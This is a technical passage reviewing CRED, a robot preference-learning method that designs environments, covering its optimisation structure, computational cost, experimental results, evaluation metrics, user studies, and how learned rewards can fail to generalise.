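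The 2026 paper represents the table as a 4 by 4 grid. Each of the seven kinds of object has its own layer of 16 zeros and ones, which makes 112 entries. The encoder reduces these to 20 numbers, with a mean and a variance for each, and the training noise is drawn to match that variance. The decoder returns the probability that each object occupies each square. If there is one object of each kind and no two share a square, about 58 million layouts are possible, so even this small table would be slow to search exhaustively.

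Compression also limits what the learner can build, because the decoder tends to produce environments like those in its training set. This can help by keeping the search away from meaningless arrangements. But if the training set contains only towns where grass lies along detours, the decoder might never put grass on a short cut, which is the one change the parcel robot needs. For the 2025 street map, Tung and colleagues tried compression with an autoencoder designed for graphs but got better results by searching the 36 street properties directly.

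More recent research suggests that 225 settings are not too many in themselves. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) favours smoother functions as the number of settings grows by increasing the model's length scale, the distance over which scores stay correlated. If the length scale grows with the square root of the number of settings, it is 15 times larger with 225 settings than with one, and the correlation in the example above returns to 0.92. With this adjustment, ordinary Bayesian optimisation clearly outperformed specialised methods on several realistic tasks. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, cites successes with more than 1,000 settings.

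Researchers still disagree about how much the model needs to be adapted. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, blamed many earlier failures on how Gaussian processes were initialised, which left the fitting procedure with gradients close to zero. They found that choosing the length scales by maximum likelihood, as the 2026 version of CRED does, is enough for state-of-the-art results. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) goes further and proposes a modified linear model, which standard references advise against. Searching the grid directly may therefore be more practical than it seemed in 2025. But these models are designed for settings that vary continuously, and a cell is either gravel or grass, so an autoencoder would still be useful for turning such choices into continuous numbers.

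### Two levels with one objective

Both papers call CRED's objective a bilevel optimisation problem. In the usual sense of the term (Pujara and Sinha, 2025, *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*), a leader makes a decision and a follower responds by pursuing its own objective. For example, a road authority sets tolls, and drivers choose the routes that suit them best. The authority can't choose the routes that would raise the most money, because drivers would not take them. In interdiction problems the two sides have opposite aims, with an attacker damaging a network and its operator trying to keep it running.

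CRED's formula has no such conflict, because both levels maximise the same information gain. The best pair in the best environment is also the best combination of pair and environment overall, so

max over θ of max over (ξ_A, ξ_B) of F = max over (θ, ξ_A, ξ_B) of F.

Tung and colleagues concede in a footnote that a single joint search is possible in principle. They keep the search in two levels because the set of possible trajectories depends on θ, which they expect would make a joint search computationally demanding. The order of the two levels doesn't affect the answer, unlike in Kleine Buening and colleagues' maximin objective.

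Splitting one problem into two levels can make it easier to solve. *Decomposition of Difficulties in Complex Optimization Problems Using a Bilevel Approach* (Sinha, Pujara and Singh, 2024) does this with ordinary optimisation problems. It keeps the same objective at both levels, which leaves the optimum unchanged, and gives the irregular variables to an evolutionary algorithm and the well-behaved ones to a classical solver. On a minimisation problem with six variables, this method found a solution with an objective value of −13.4, compared with −11.96 for the solution the paper cites from earlier literature. CRED makes a similar division between a planner, which is good at finding long sequences of actions in a fixed environment, and Bayesian optimisation, which can handle a few settings whose effects have no simple formula.

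The footnote's argument is strongest for Lunar Lander, where wind changes the possible trajectories. When θ changes only street surfaces, the same routes exist in every version of the town. A learner could instead choose two routes first, then choose the surfaces that make comparing them most revealing.

"Bilevel" describes CRED's algorithm better than its formula. Each trajectory that the inner search proposes maximises the reward under some sampled weights w_k, not the information gain. The algorithm therefore solves

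max over θ of max over i, j of F(ξ_i*(θ), ξ_j*(θ); θ), where ξ_k*(θ) maximises w_k · Φ(ξ, θ).

Here the planner is a follower with its own objective, so the way it breaks ties can change a question's score. In the town with 2 metres of grass on the short route, the two routes are equally good under (−1, −1). The question's CRED score is 0.13 bits if the planner returns the long route, but zero if it returns the short one, because both candidates then have the same route. Bilevel theory handles such ties by assuming either that the follower picks the response that is best for the leader (the optimistic position) or that it picks the worst (the pessimistic position).

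### When the inner search falls short

In a standard bilevel problem, a mistake at the lower level can invalidate the whole solution. If the road authority overlooks a free side street, it may set a toll that nobody pays. *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* (2017) therefore counts only optimal responses as feasible, and *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) requires an algorithm to guarantee the global optimum at the lower level.

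CRED is less sensitive to poor policy training. If PPO trains a mediocre policy, the robot can still execute the resulting trajectory, and CRED calculates the information gain from that trajectory's features. The question is still valid, and its score doesn't depend on the trajectory being optimal. The only drawback is that CRED may miss a better question.

However, these missed questions can mislead the outer search. Apart from errors in estimating information gain, the inner search can only underestimate how informative an environment's best question is, and it may do so by much more in some environments than in others. The Gaussian process then predicts high information gain where the inner search does well, even if better questions exist elsewhere.

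The inner search also makes scores jump. With slightly less than 2 metres of grass on the short route, both candidates produce that route and the score is zero. With slightly more, (−1, −1) produces the long route instead and the score jumps to about 0.13 bits. The true value of the best question rises smoothly through this point, because the robot could already compare the two routes below 2 metres. According to Frazier, a Gaussian process typically requires a continuous function, and a jump can make its predictions less accurate on both sides.

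CRED samples the weights at random, so the same environment can receive different scores in different runs. The basic form of Bayesian optimisation assumes that repeating a trial would give the same result. By default, bayes_opt does not accept the same setting twice, although its documentation suggests allowing repeats when results are noisy. Because the learner takes the highest of many noisy estimates, it also tends to choose environments whose scores are too high by chance. The learner could reduce this problem by rescoring the leading pairs with a larger sample of weights, which would require no new planning.

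### The cost of one question

Suppose CRED tries 20 environments for each question and keeps 10 weight vectors in each. It must find 10 × 20 = 200 trajectories. The 10 trajectories in each environment form 45 pairs, so it must also calculate 45 × 20 = 900 information gains. In a fixed environment, the same inner search would need only 10 trajectories and 45 information gains.

Tung and colleagues do not report how many environments they tried per question. They used bayes_opt's default settings unless they stated otherwise, and the library's current default is five random trials followed by 25 guided ones. That would mean 300 trajectories and 1,350 pairs for each question. The learner has to repeat the search every time because each answer changes its belief, and therefore the score of every environment.

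Scoring the pairs usually takes less time than planning. If 1,000 sampled weight vectors represent the belief, scoring 900 pairs requires 900,000 evaluations of the choice formula, and an ordinary computer can do that in well under a second. Planning time varies far more. If computing a route on a small street map takes a tenth of a second, 200 routes take 20 seconds. If each trajectory requires ten minutes of reinforcement learning, 200 trajectories take 33 hours when run one after another. The difficulty of the planning problems matters more than their number. He and Dragan's system, for example, solved 32,000 in about four minutes.

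In 2025, Tung and colleagues suggested training the policies in parallel, or using meta-learning to train one policy that adapts quickly to different reward weights. Parallel training is straightforward within an environment because the ten policies do not depend on one another. With ten processors, the 33 hours would fall to a little over three. A single adaptable policy could save more, but in a task like Lunar Lander it would have to adapt to the wind as well as the weights.

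The 2026 paper suggests evaluating several environments in parallel and finding faster approximations of information gain. Parallel evaluation complicates Bayesian optimisation, which uses each result to choose the next environment. A learner that picks five environments at once has to pick the last four without knowing how the first one scored. Faster approximations of information gain would save little time where planning takes most of it, unless they could also estimate an environment's value without finding the trajectories.

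The learner could also shorten the wait by planning while the person thinks. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the learner could start preparing a next question for each as soon as it asks the current one. This would double the computation, and it would eliminate the wait only if planning took no longer than the person took to answer.

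## Whether designed environments improve elicitation

CRED changes two things about preference learning at once. It invents environments, and in each one it generates trajectories that suit rival guesses about the person's reward. To measure what the invented environments contribute, an experiment has to vary the environments while producing the trajectories in the same way throughout. Tung and colleagues tested CRED in both of their papers, using trajectories from three sources:

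- Random rollouts come from a robot that acts at random. The learner picks the most informative pair from a pool of them.
- Mean-belief rollouts come from a robot that follows the best policy for the average reward under the current belief, with one random action in four.
- Counterfactual trajectories come from CRED's inner search.

The learner made its queries in one fixed environment, in randomly drawn environments (domain randomisation), or in environments designed by the outer search. Not every experiment includes every combination.

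| Trajectories | Fixed environment | Random environments | Designed environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts | 2025, 2026 | 2026, user study | – |
| Mean-belief rollouts | 2025, 2026, user study | 2026 | 2025, 2026 |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 2025, 2026 | 2026 | 2025, 2026, user study (CRED) |

Comparing results within a row shows the effect of changing the environments, and comparing them within a column shows the effect of changing the trajectories.

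All the simulations used ten simulated users. To make the users differ widely, Tung and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight vectors, sorted them into ten clusters of similar vectors, and gave each user the centre of one cluster as their true weights.

### Ten simulated users on a grid and a street map

In the 2025 grid task, a robot crosses a 15-by-15-cell map from one corner to the opposite one, and its reward depends on the terrain along its path. GPT-4, a language model, generated the maps. The fixed-environment learners used only a map called "arid highlands" for their queries, while CRED could also use maps it built from a compressed vector of five numbers. Tung and colleagues then tested the learned rewards on three other maps. They report similar results after training on a different map.

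In the street-map task, the training network had nine junctions, with distances between 1 and 5. The test networks came from real street data and had distances of up to 405, though most were far shorter. The task therefore tests whether the learned trade-offs still work on much larger maps.

To measure behaviour on the test maps, Tung and colleagues sampled weights from the final belief, trained a policy for each sample, and used three measures to compare it with the best policy for the true weights. Reward lost is the shortfall as a percentage of the best policy's reward. Policy accuracy is the share of states where both policies choose the same action. Route overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of places both routes visit divided by the number at least one visits. The ± figures in the results are standard deviations.

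| Method | Grid: reward lost (%) | Grid: policy accuracy | Grid: route overlap | Streets: reward lost (%) | Streets: policy accuracy | Streets: route overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts, fixed | 4.43 ± 13.49 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.90 ± 0.22 | 0.33 ± 1.28 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Mean-belief, fixed | 6.32 ± 17.05 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.18 | 0.62 ± 2.35 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.11 |
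| Mean-belief, designed | 4.77 ± 15.26 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.20 | 3.49 ± 10.62 | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.92 ± 0.14 |
| Counterfactual, fixed | 4.54 ± 13.88 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.24 | 1.72 ± 7.49 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.07 |
| CRED | 0.70 ± 6.58 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.12 | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Designing environments did little to help the mean-belief learner. On the grid, the learner with designed environments did about as well as random rollouts on the training map. On the street map, it lost more reward with designed environments than without them. Counterfactual trajectories in a fixed environment were also no better than random rollouts on the grid, and were worse on the street map. Only the combination of designed environments and counterfactual trajectories beat the other methods.

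The mean-belief learner's trajectories may explain this. A designed environment is only as useful as the pair of trajectories the learner finds in it, and two mean-belief rollouts follow the same plan. A corner-to-corner route on the grid takes at least 28 moves without diagonals. Taking a random action one time in four mostly adds small detours to that route and rarely produces a second route that follows a different plan. The outer search then ranks environments by how informative those detours are. In a web post about the paper, Tung, Hayes and Roncone show examples in which the mean-belief trajectories look very similar.

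Tung and colleagues report that CRED's advantage was statistically significant on the grid but not on the street map. The policy accuracy result on the grid is fairly solid, since a gap of 0.05 with such small spreads would be significant even with one result per user. The reward result is weaker because, with such large spreads, a gap of 3.7 points would need about 60 results per method to reach significance, and ten users and three test maps give only 30 combinations. The test presumably counted several policies sampled from the same belief as separate results, although they are not independent.

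The street map left little room for improvement. Policy accuracy was already about 90% before the first question, because the reward strongly favoured reaching the goal. Tung and colleagues correctly report that CRED reduced lost reward by 97%, but the reduction was from 0.33% to 0.01%. They argue that small differences in policy accuracy and route overlap can hide large differences in how well the robot follows a preference. Lost reward measures this more directly, though, and it was already small. Designing environments for the mean-belief learner appeared to do harm, but this probably reflects a few very bad results rather than a general decline. Loss can't fall below zero, and its standard deviation was 10.62 around a mean of 3.49.

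CRED also converged faster, within 15 questions, while random rollouts took about 25 when they converged at all. Its questions had higher information gain over the first ten rounds and left a belief with lower entropy. This is weaker evidence, because CRED maximises information gain, and a low-entropy belief can still be concentrated around the wrong weights.

Comparing CRED with counterfactual trajectories on the fixed map best isolates the effect of the environment in this experiment. The comparison shows that asking queries in several environments helped, but not whether choosing those environments for their information gain helped, because no learner in the 2025 paper used random environments.

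### Random environments as the alternative

The 2026 paper added that comparison and tested it on Lunar Lander, the coffee-carrying arm (Tabletop) and street navigation (Navigation). Tung and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between true and learned rewards, where 1 is perfect. CRED's final average accuracy was 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in Tabletop and 0.906 in Navigation. Its accuracy passed 0.95 within four questions in Lunar Lander and ten in Tabletop, but leveled off below 0.95 after around 16 questions in Navigation.

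The mean-belief learner in a fixed environment stalled at about 0.6 and found no informative questions after roughly the eighth. The similarity of its trajectories is a more likely cause than its confinement to one environment, which is the explanation Tung and colleagues give. They report that the learner did about as well in random environments as in the fixed one, and they left the random version out of the user study for that reason. The 2025 results also suggest that similar trajectories were the cause.

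The 2026 paper also tested CRED with one component removed at a time. One reduced version used counterfactual trajectories in a fixed environment, and the other used mean-belief rollouts in designed environments. In every task, both had either lower final accuracy or slower convergence than CRED. The paper plots these results as learning curves and gives no final values in the text, so the size of the loss is less clear than in the 2025 results. In some tasks, a reduced version may have converged more slowly but eventually matched CRED's accuracy. This could have happened in Lunar Lander, where the reward depends on only two features, vertical speed and horizontal position. The lander can vary both in any wind, so a fixed wind speed probably doesn't prevent queries from revealing either weight, and choosing the wind may mainly reduce the number of questions needed.

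Tung and colleagues let each learner that used random environments sample as many of them as CRED's outer search evaluated. The learner that generated counterfactual trajectories in random environments did worse than CRED in all three tasks. This comparison comes closest to isolating the choice of environment, since both learners generate trajectories in the same way and have access to the same number of environments.

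The paper leaves unclear whether the random learner scored all its environments and asked about the best one, or asked in a random environment without comparing it to the others. In the first case, the learner was also choosing by information gain, and CRED's advantage comes from searching more efficiently than random sampling. In the second, the experiment tests whether choosing environments helps at all. Matching the number of environments makes more sense under the first reading. In that case, the random learner is a strong competitor in Lunar Lander, where wind power is the only setting. With 30 random draws, the default number of trials in CRED's optimisation library, there is a 79% chance that at least one falls in the most informative 5% of the range.

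Navigation was an exception, because random rollouts in random environments did no worse than CRED there, even without counterfactual trajectories or designed environments. Tung and colleagues explain that random rollouts don't have to reach the goal, so their features can vary more. A rollout that wanders over grass for the whole trial shows clearly how much grass matters, while two sensible delivery routes may differ by only a few metres of grass. Random rollouts also lost less reward than every method except CRED in the 2025 street task.

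The exception shows that CRED isn't always necessary when the user is simulated. Simulated users compare two aimless routes as easily as two purposeful ones, but people may not. Tung and colleagues don't mention the exception on their project page, where they state that CRED outperforms the versions with random environments.

The advantage over random environments is also hard to size, because the 2026 text gives neither numbers nor significance tests for it.

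### What the correlation measures

The 2025 paper scored behaviour, while the 2026 paper scored the learned reward function directly. Tung and colleagues took the range of each feature from a set of sampled trajectories, laid a grid of feature vectors over those ranges, and calculated the true and learned rewards at every grid point. They measured accuracy as the correlation r between the true and learned rewards.

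Because the reward is linear, this has a simple form. On a full grid, every value of one feature occurs with every value of the others, so the features are uncorrelated and

r = Σ s_k² w_k ŵ_k / √(Σ s_k² w_k² × Σ s_k² ŵ_k²),

where w_k is the true weight on feature k, ŵ_k is the learned weight and s_k is the standard deviation of the feature over the grid. If all the features have the same spread, r is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. A correlation of 0.998 then corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees, and 0.906 to about 25 degrees.

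The measure rightly ignores the overall scale of the weights, but weights can score well on it and still produce poor behaviour, or score badly and produce good behaviour. This is easy to check with the true weights from the Navigation part of the user study, which were −1 for path length, and −0.1, −2, −5 and −0.1 for each unit of distance on paving, grass, asphalt and concrete. (Tung and colleagues rescaled the vector to length 1, which changes nothing here.) A metre of grass therefore lowers the reward by 3, 1 for the length and 2 for the surface. The last column below assumes equal spreads.

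| Weights (length, paving, grass, asphalt, concrete) | Cost per metre of paving, grass, asphalt, concrete | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| True: (−1, −0.1, −2, −5, −0.1) | 1.1, 3, 6, 1.1 | 1 |
| Ignores grass: (−1, −0.1, 0, −5, −0.1) | 1.1, 1, 6, 1.1 | 0.93 |
| Shifted: (−3, 1.9, 0, −3, 1.9) | 1.1, 3, 6, 1.1 | 0.64 |

A robot that ignored grass would have a correlation score of 0.93, higher than CRED's final average in the Navigation simulations. Given a choice between 10 metres of grass and 11 metres of paving, it would take the grass and lose 30 points instead of 12.1. Large weights dominate the correlation, so a robot that is right about asphalt can score well despite its mistake about grass, even if it operates in a town without any asphalt.

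The shifted weights have a much lower correlation but cause no errors. They move 2 points per metre from the surfaces to the length, which leaves every route's total points unchanged as long as each metre lies on exactly one of the four surfaces. The surface distances then add up to the length in any town the outer search could build, so no comparison of routes could distinguish these weights from the true ones. The missing direction described earlier for single environments is therefore missing in all of them. The grid of feature vectors hides this because it includes combinations that no route can have, such as a length of 400 metres with 400 metres of grass and 400 metres of asphalt.

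The simulations described surfaces as proportions of the route. If the listed surfaces cover every street, these proportions must add up to 1, which creates a similar ambiguity. This may partly explain why Navigation had the lowest accuracy. The ambiguity would lower the highest accuracy any method could reach, and it wouldn't necessarily favour CRED.

The 2025 behavioural measures also have weaknesses. Policy accuracy counts states that the robot would never enter. Route overlap penalises a robot for taking a different but equally good route. All three measures average over policies sampled from the belief, while a deployed robot would usually plan for the average reward. They would therefore understate how well a robot performs when the learner's belief is wide but centred on the right weights.

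Merker and colleagues used a measure that falls between the two approaches. They ranked a separate set of test trajectories by the learned reward, took the top 20, and reported the average true reward of those 20, scaled by the range of true rewards in the set. The measure needs no further planning, and a mistake in the learned reward lowers the score only if it puts worse trajectories in the top 20. Applied to a good set of delivery routes, it would penalise the robot that ignored grass and give the shifted weights the top score.

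### Twenty-five people with six questions each

Simulated users can't show whether people find the questions answerable, so Tung and colleagues recruited 25 participants aged 20 to 39 on their university campus. Each participant answered six questions with each of three methods on each of two tasks, for a total of 36. The order of the methods was random for each task. The trajectories were drawn as arrows over a picture of the table or streets.

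In the tabletop task, participants were told to keep the robot from passing over electronics. In the street task, they were told to keep it off asphalt, and that it could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. These instructions stood in for a true reward, so the learned weights could be scored by correlation. Participants also rated how easy the choices were, from 1 to 7, and filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The results table gives medians, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) in brackets.

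| Measure | CRED | Random rollouts, random environments | Mean-belief rollouts, fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, Tabletop | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.88) |
| Correlation, Navigation | 0.78 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.59) |
| Ease of choosing (higher is better) | 6.0 (1.75) | 4.5 (3.75) | 5.0 (2.00) |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 (1.33) | 2.67 (1.92) | 2.33 (1.00) |

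CRED had the best median on every measure. Using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests corrected for multiple comparisons, Tung and colleagues found that CRED was significantly better than both baselines in every comparison except Tabletop accuracy against random rollouts in random environments, where the difference was not significant despite medians of 0.97 and 0.75. The project page nevertheless reports that CRED significantly outperformed both baselines on accuracy.

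Tung and colleagues noticed a few outliers for both methods in that task and suggest that some participants may not have followed the instructions. The test ranks participants by the size of the difference between their two scores, then adds up the ranks on each side, so a few people who did much better with random rollouts can outweigh many who did slightly better with CRED. But with 25 participants, one or two such people can't cancel an otherwise consistent advantage, so at least three or four must have taught the robot much better with random rollouts. CRED's typical result was excellent, but it failed for a noticeable minority, and a mistake is hard to correct with only six answers.

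In Navigation, random rollouts in random environments matched CRED with simulated users but were clearly behind with people. Tung and colleagues explain that people found the aimless trajectories harder to interpret, which fits the ease and workload ratings. The number of questions could also have contributed. The simulations ran long enough for slower methods to catch up, while each participant answered only six questions per method and task. Comparing the simulated learners after six questions would help separate the two explanations.

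The study can't show how much designing environments contributed, because every pair of methods differed in both the trajectories and the environments they used. CRED used counterfactual trajectories in designed environments, one alternative used random rollouts in random environments, and the other used mean-belief rollouts in a fixed environment. Testing counterfactual trajectories in a fixed environment would have shown whether people benefit from the redesign itself, and testing them in random environments would have shown whether the choice of redesign matters. Tung and colleagues limited the study to three conditions to avoid tiring the participants, and adding these two would have meant 60 questions per person.

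The ratings are just as hard to attribute. Two purposeful routes to the same door are probably easier to compare than two random walks in any environment. A designed environment could make the choice easier by exaggerating the difference between the routes, or harder by making the scene less familiar, and the study measured only the combined effect.

Merker and colleagues used a design that avoids this problem. Twelve people taught a simulated arm to carry a mug, each under all four combinations of two factors. The factors were the learner's starting belief, which affects the questions it chooses, and whether a note told people which feature to watch. Both improved the behaviour that the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). The notes reduced workload, but the starting belief had no effect on it (p = 0.985),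 so better-chosen questions didn't necessarily feel easier. A similar experiment would answer the open question about CRED by testing fixed and designed environments, each with both random and counterfactual trajectories.

Both studies told participants what to prefer, which limits what the accuracy scores mean. The instructions said to avoid asphalt but didn't say how strongly. The true reward subtracts 6 points for each metre of asphalt and 1.1 for each metre of paving, so the robot should cross 100 metres of asphalt rather than take a paved detour of more than about 545 metres. A participant who always avoided asphalt would follow the instruction and still give answers that count as wrong. The instructions also didn't mention paving or concrete, the two surfaces with the smallest penalties. Errors of this kind could affect every method, and may be another reason for the lower correlations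 in Navigation.

An assigned preference is also simpler than a real one. In the tabletop task, Tung and colleagues grouped the objects into fruit, accessories and electronics. The learner had to recover a weight for each group and one for trajectory length, with true values of −0.1, −0.1, −2 and −1 respectively. If all four features had equal spreads, a learner that penalized only electronics would already have a correlation of 0.89. CRED's median of 0.97 is better and shows that six questions can recover a clear rule with one main trade-off, but not that they can recover what someone wants when no preference has been assigned. The researchers also demonstrated some of the learned rewards on real robots, including a four-legged Unitree Go1, but reported no measurements from these demonstrations.

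### Replication and related evidence

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of CRED, or a method built on it, by October 2026, so every result about designed environments for preference queries comes from one research group. This is not surprising, since the paper was accepted at that year's International Conference on Robotics and Automation. Other recent work still selects questions from fixed pools. Zhou and Biyik, for example, give their algorithm a pool of unlabelled queries at the start.

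Research in which the person, rather than the learner, changes the environment independently supports the underlying idea. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses an ambiguity in physical corrections. When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves relative to everything else on the table, so the learner can't be sure which object mattered. In the paper's method, the person instead moves the objects until the robot's motion is acceptable. The robot repeats the same motion throughout, so only the objects can explain the edit.

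In one test, a cup sat next to a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models learned this from corrections to the arm's movement. They all predicted low reward around the initial positions of both objects. A model that describes each object by its type, attributes and position relative to the gripper learned something close to the true preference from edits that moved the laptop away.

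This comparison keeps the model the same and changes the kind of feedback, so it isolates the benefit of varying the scene better than the CRED user study does. But the benefit depended on the model. Two versions based on graph neural networks penalized too wide an area, and an earlier baseline method did not link the penalty to the laptop at all. Ngui and colleagues also produced all the corrections and edits themselves, knowing which object the robot should avoid. They plan a user study on how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

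## Whether answers from invented environments hold elsewhere

An answer about a simulated town helps the parcel robot only if it also predicts what the operator wants in the real town. Tung and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they assume the true reward generalises and the robot knows the features. Their simulated users met both conditions because each was built with one fixed set of weights over the features the learner measured. A real operator may not meet them, and redesigning the environment can turn a small mismatch into a large one.

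### When the same surface matters differently

Suppose the operator minds grass only when it is wet. Their weights on length and grass are (−1, 0) on a dry day and (−1, −1) on a wet one. The simulator shows the town with 4 metres of grass, dry half the time and wet the other half, and the learner does not record which. The operator picks the short route 88% of the time when the grass is dry and 12% when it is wet, so 50% overall. If the weight on length is fixed at −1, the learner infers that the two routes score equally and estimates the weight on grass as −0.5.

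That weight is wrong in both wet and dry weather. In a real town with the same layout, the robot would rate the two routes equally and choose between them at random, losing an average of 1 point per trip. If the simulator had shown only dry grass, the robot would have learned a weight of 0 and would lose 2 points on every wet day. Asking more questions would only make the robot more confident in the wrong weight.

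Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, offer a way to keep the weights constant. Their example is a kitchen robot that may pass over a stove that is off but should keep its distance from a hot one. They argue that the person values safety equally in both cases and that the heat only changes how much distance from the stove matters for safety, so the context belongs in the features. A calibrated feature takes an ordinary feature φ and the full state s, and returns an adjusted value φ′(φ(s), s). With the stove off, every distance should get the same value. For the parcel robot, a calibrated feature would count metres of wet grass and ignore dry grass, and a single weight of −1 would then fit all the operator's answers.

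The robot learns the adjustment from contextual feature queries. In each query, a person sees two states and chooses the one in which the robot better respects a particular feature, or says there is no difference. One state might have an empty mug near a laptop and the other a full mug near it. CRED's queries never include this comparison because both trajectories in a query share one environment, so CRED would have to infer the effect of a full mug from separate answers.

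In simulations with a robot arm, calibrated features matched the accuracy of multi-task baselines with a tenth as many preference queries. With only five to ten queries, they were up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude the 100 or 300 queries that each method first used to learn its features. In the experiments where context affected a single feature, the calibrated-feature method was also given the identity of that feature, while the baselines had to learn it. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

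Twelve people then taught the arm how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how the heat of a stove should affect its distance from the stove. They rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the unadjusted ones. The ratings rose with the number of queries but levelled off between 50 and 100 per feature. For distance from a person, half the participants wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five variations. For the stove, seven broadly agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A designer therefore can't write the effect of context into the simulator once and expect it to suit every operator. However, 50 queries per feature is a lot for someone who was supposed to answer six.

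Choosing environments could lower that number. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues drew their queries at random, and in simulation the learned features still varied with distance from a stove that was off. They suggest active learning. If stove heat were one of the environment parameters, an outer search could turn the stove off and generate queries in which only distance varies. The search could then also investigate how preferences change with context, as long as the model can represent that context.

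### When a redesign changes something the model does not measure

If the state leaves out the weather, no calibrated feature can depend on wetness. The same is true of anything else the operator notices in the scene but the model leaves out.

Suppose the operator has no objection to grass but dislikes disturbing people in their front gardens, with a penalty of 1 point per metre. The model's only features are length and grass. In the operator's town, all the grass is in front gardens. A learner trained on queries about that town infers the weights (−1, −1) and behaves correctly there, because grass is a proxy for gardens.

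Now the outer search lays 4 metres of grass across a short cut with no houses. The operator sees nobody to disturb and usually takes the short route, so the robot learns that grass is harmless. In the real town, it then drives through 4 metres of gardens to save 2 metres of travel, and loses 2 points each time. It would have done better with questions set in the real town, even though they looked uninformative.

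In general, suppose the hidden quantity has weight v, the true weight on grass is w_g, and every metre of grass in the designed towns comes with c units of the hidden quantity. The learner then finds

learned weight on grass = w_g + vc.

If each metre of grass in the deployment environment comes with c′ units of the unmeasured feature, the correct weight there is w_g + vc′, so the error is v(c − c′). Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In the example, v = −1, c = 0 and c′ = 1, which gives an error of +1. A learner that stays in the deployment environment avoids this error because c equals c′. Environment design is valuable because it can separate two features that normally occur together, but this separation does harm when the model measures only one of them.

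But varied environments can also reveal that the model omits a feature. If the search generates some towns where the grass is in gardens and others where it isn't, the operator will give opposite answers to questions that the model represents identically. Repeated inconsistency of this kind is hard to explain as noise, and a designer who looks at pictures of the towns may well notice the gardens.

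The learner doesn't have to start again after such a discovery. In the procedure that He and Dragan describe, a feature can be added halfway through. The system measures the new feature on the trajectories produced by every reward function the designer has written so far, then recomputes the belief over the enlarged set of weights. A learner that uses comparisons could do the same with its old questions if it has stored the scenes, but it can't count the gardens if it kept only the lengths and metres of grass.

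Another option is to predict the reward with a neural network instead of hand-picked features, as ReQueST did for its questions about hypothetical behaviour. The network can in principle respond to anything visible in the picture, but it needs far more feedback than a model with two weights. It can also learn to rely on the wrong detail if grass and gardens always appear together in the scenes.

### Larger distances and firmer choices

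Under the choice model, people are more likely to pick the option they prefer when the difference in reward is larger. Doubling every distance in the town with 4 metres of grass makes the short route 8 metres of grass and the long one 12 metres of paving. In the model, this raises the chance that the operator picks their preferred route from 88% to 98%, and the information gain from 0.47 bits to 0.87.

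A real operator might see the two towns as versions of the same choice, since in both the short route is two-thirds as long as the other and covered in grass. If they still pick the preferred route only 88% of the time, their answers don't provide the extra 0.4 bits. Tests with simulated users who answer according to the formula can't reveal this problem, because those users do become more decided at the predicted rate. The consequences below are derived from the formula and are not published experimental findings.

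The simplest consequence is overconfidence. After one answer in the doubled town, the learner assigns a candidate 98% probability when it should assign 88%. It may then stop querying too early, or use its next queries on a different uncertainty.

Mixing towns of different sizes can also distort the trade-off between features. Suppose the operator's weights are (−1, −1) and they choose their preferred route 88% of the time whatever the size of the town. From the small paved town, where one route is 2 metres shorter, the learner correctly infers a weight of −1 on length. In the doubled town with grass, the operator picks the short route 12% of the time, which the model reads as a deficit of 2 points. That route saves 4 metres and crosses 8 metres of grass, so the learner solves

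4 + 8w_g = −2

and gets w_g = −0.75. A robot with this weight would cross 4 metres of grass to save 3.5 metres of travel, although the operator would rather it didn't. Had all the questions come from towns of the same size, every weight would have shrunk by the same factor and the robot's choices would have been right.

Normalising the features is a partial remedy. Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to have a variance of 1 when the robot acts at random. If this scaling is set once for all towns, it no longer matters whether distances are in metres or miles, but the search can still enlarge the town. Rescaling each feature separately in every town would cancel the doubling, but it would also remove differences that matter. The towns with 2 and 4 metres of grass would have the same feature values, although an operator who dislikes grass is indifferent in one and prefers the long route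 in the other. Dividing both features by the same number, such as the average length of the two routes, would remove only the effect of size and preserve the trade-off. This would suit an operator who judges differences in proportion, but somebody would first have to test whether operators do.

Fitting a noise level helps with overconfidence, but it makes exaggeration more attractive. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues multiply all rewards by an unknown number β, which the learner can estimate along with the weights. A lower β means a less decided person. With β = 0.5, the question is worth 0.16 bits in the original town and 0.47 in the doubled one, so doubling the distances now nearly triples the information gain. The problem arises because people's decisiveness changes with the size of the distances, and a single β only describes how decided someone is on average. CRED fits no separate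 noise level, but it allows weight vectors shorter than 1, which can represent a less decided person and have the same limitation.

Assuming a constant rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, restrains the search more effectively. No question can then yield more than 0.71 bits, and the doubled town already yields 0.65, so making it even larger would add little.

The designer can also limit the settings directly, as Tung and colleagues did with wind power in Lunar Lander. But the search will tend to pick settings near the upper limit, so whoever sets the limit effectively chooses the size of the town. A sensible limit would be based on places the operator knows. Asking a few of the same questions at two sizes would also help, because the choice rates would show whether this operator's choices become more consistent as the town grows.

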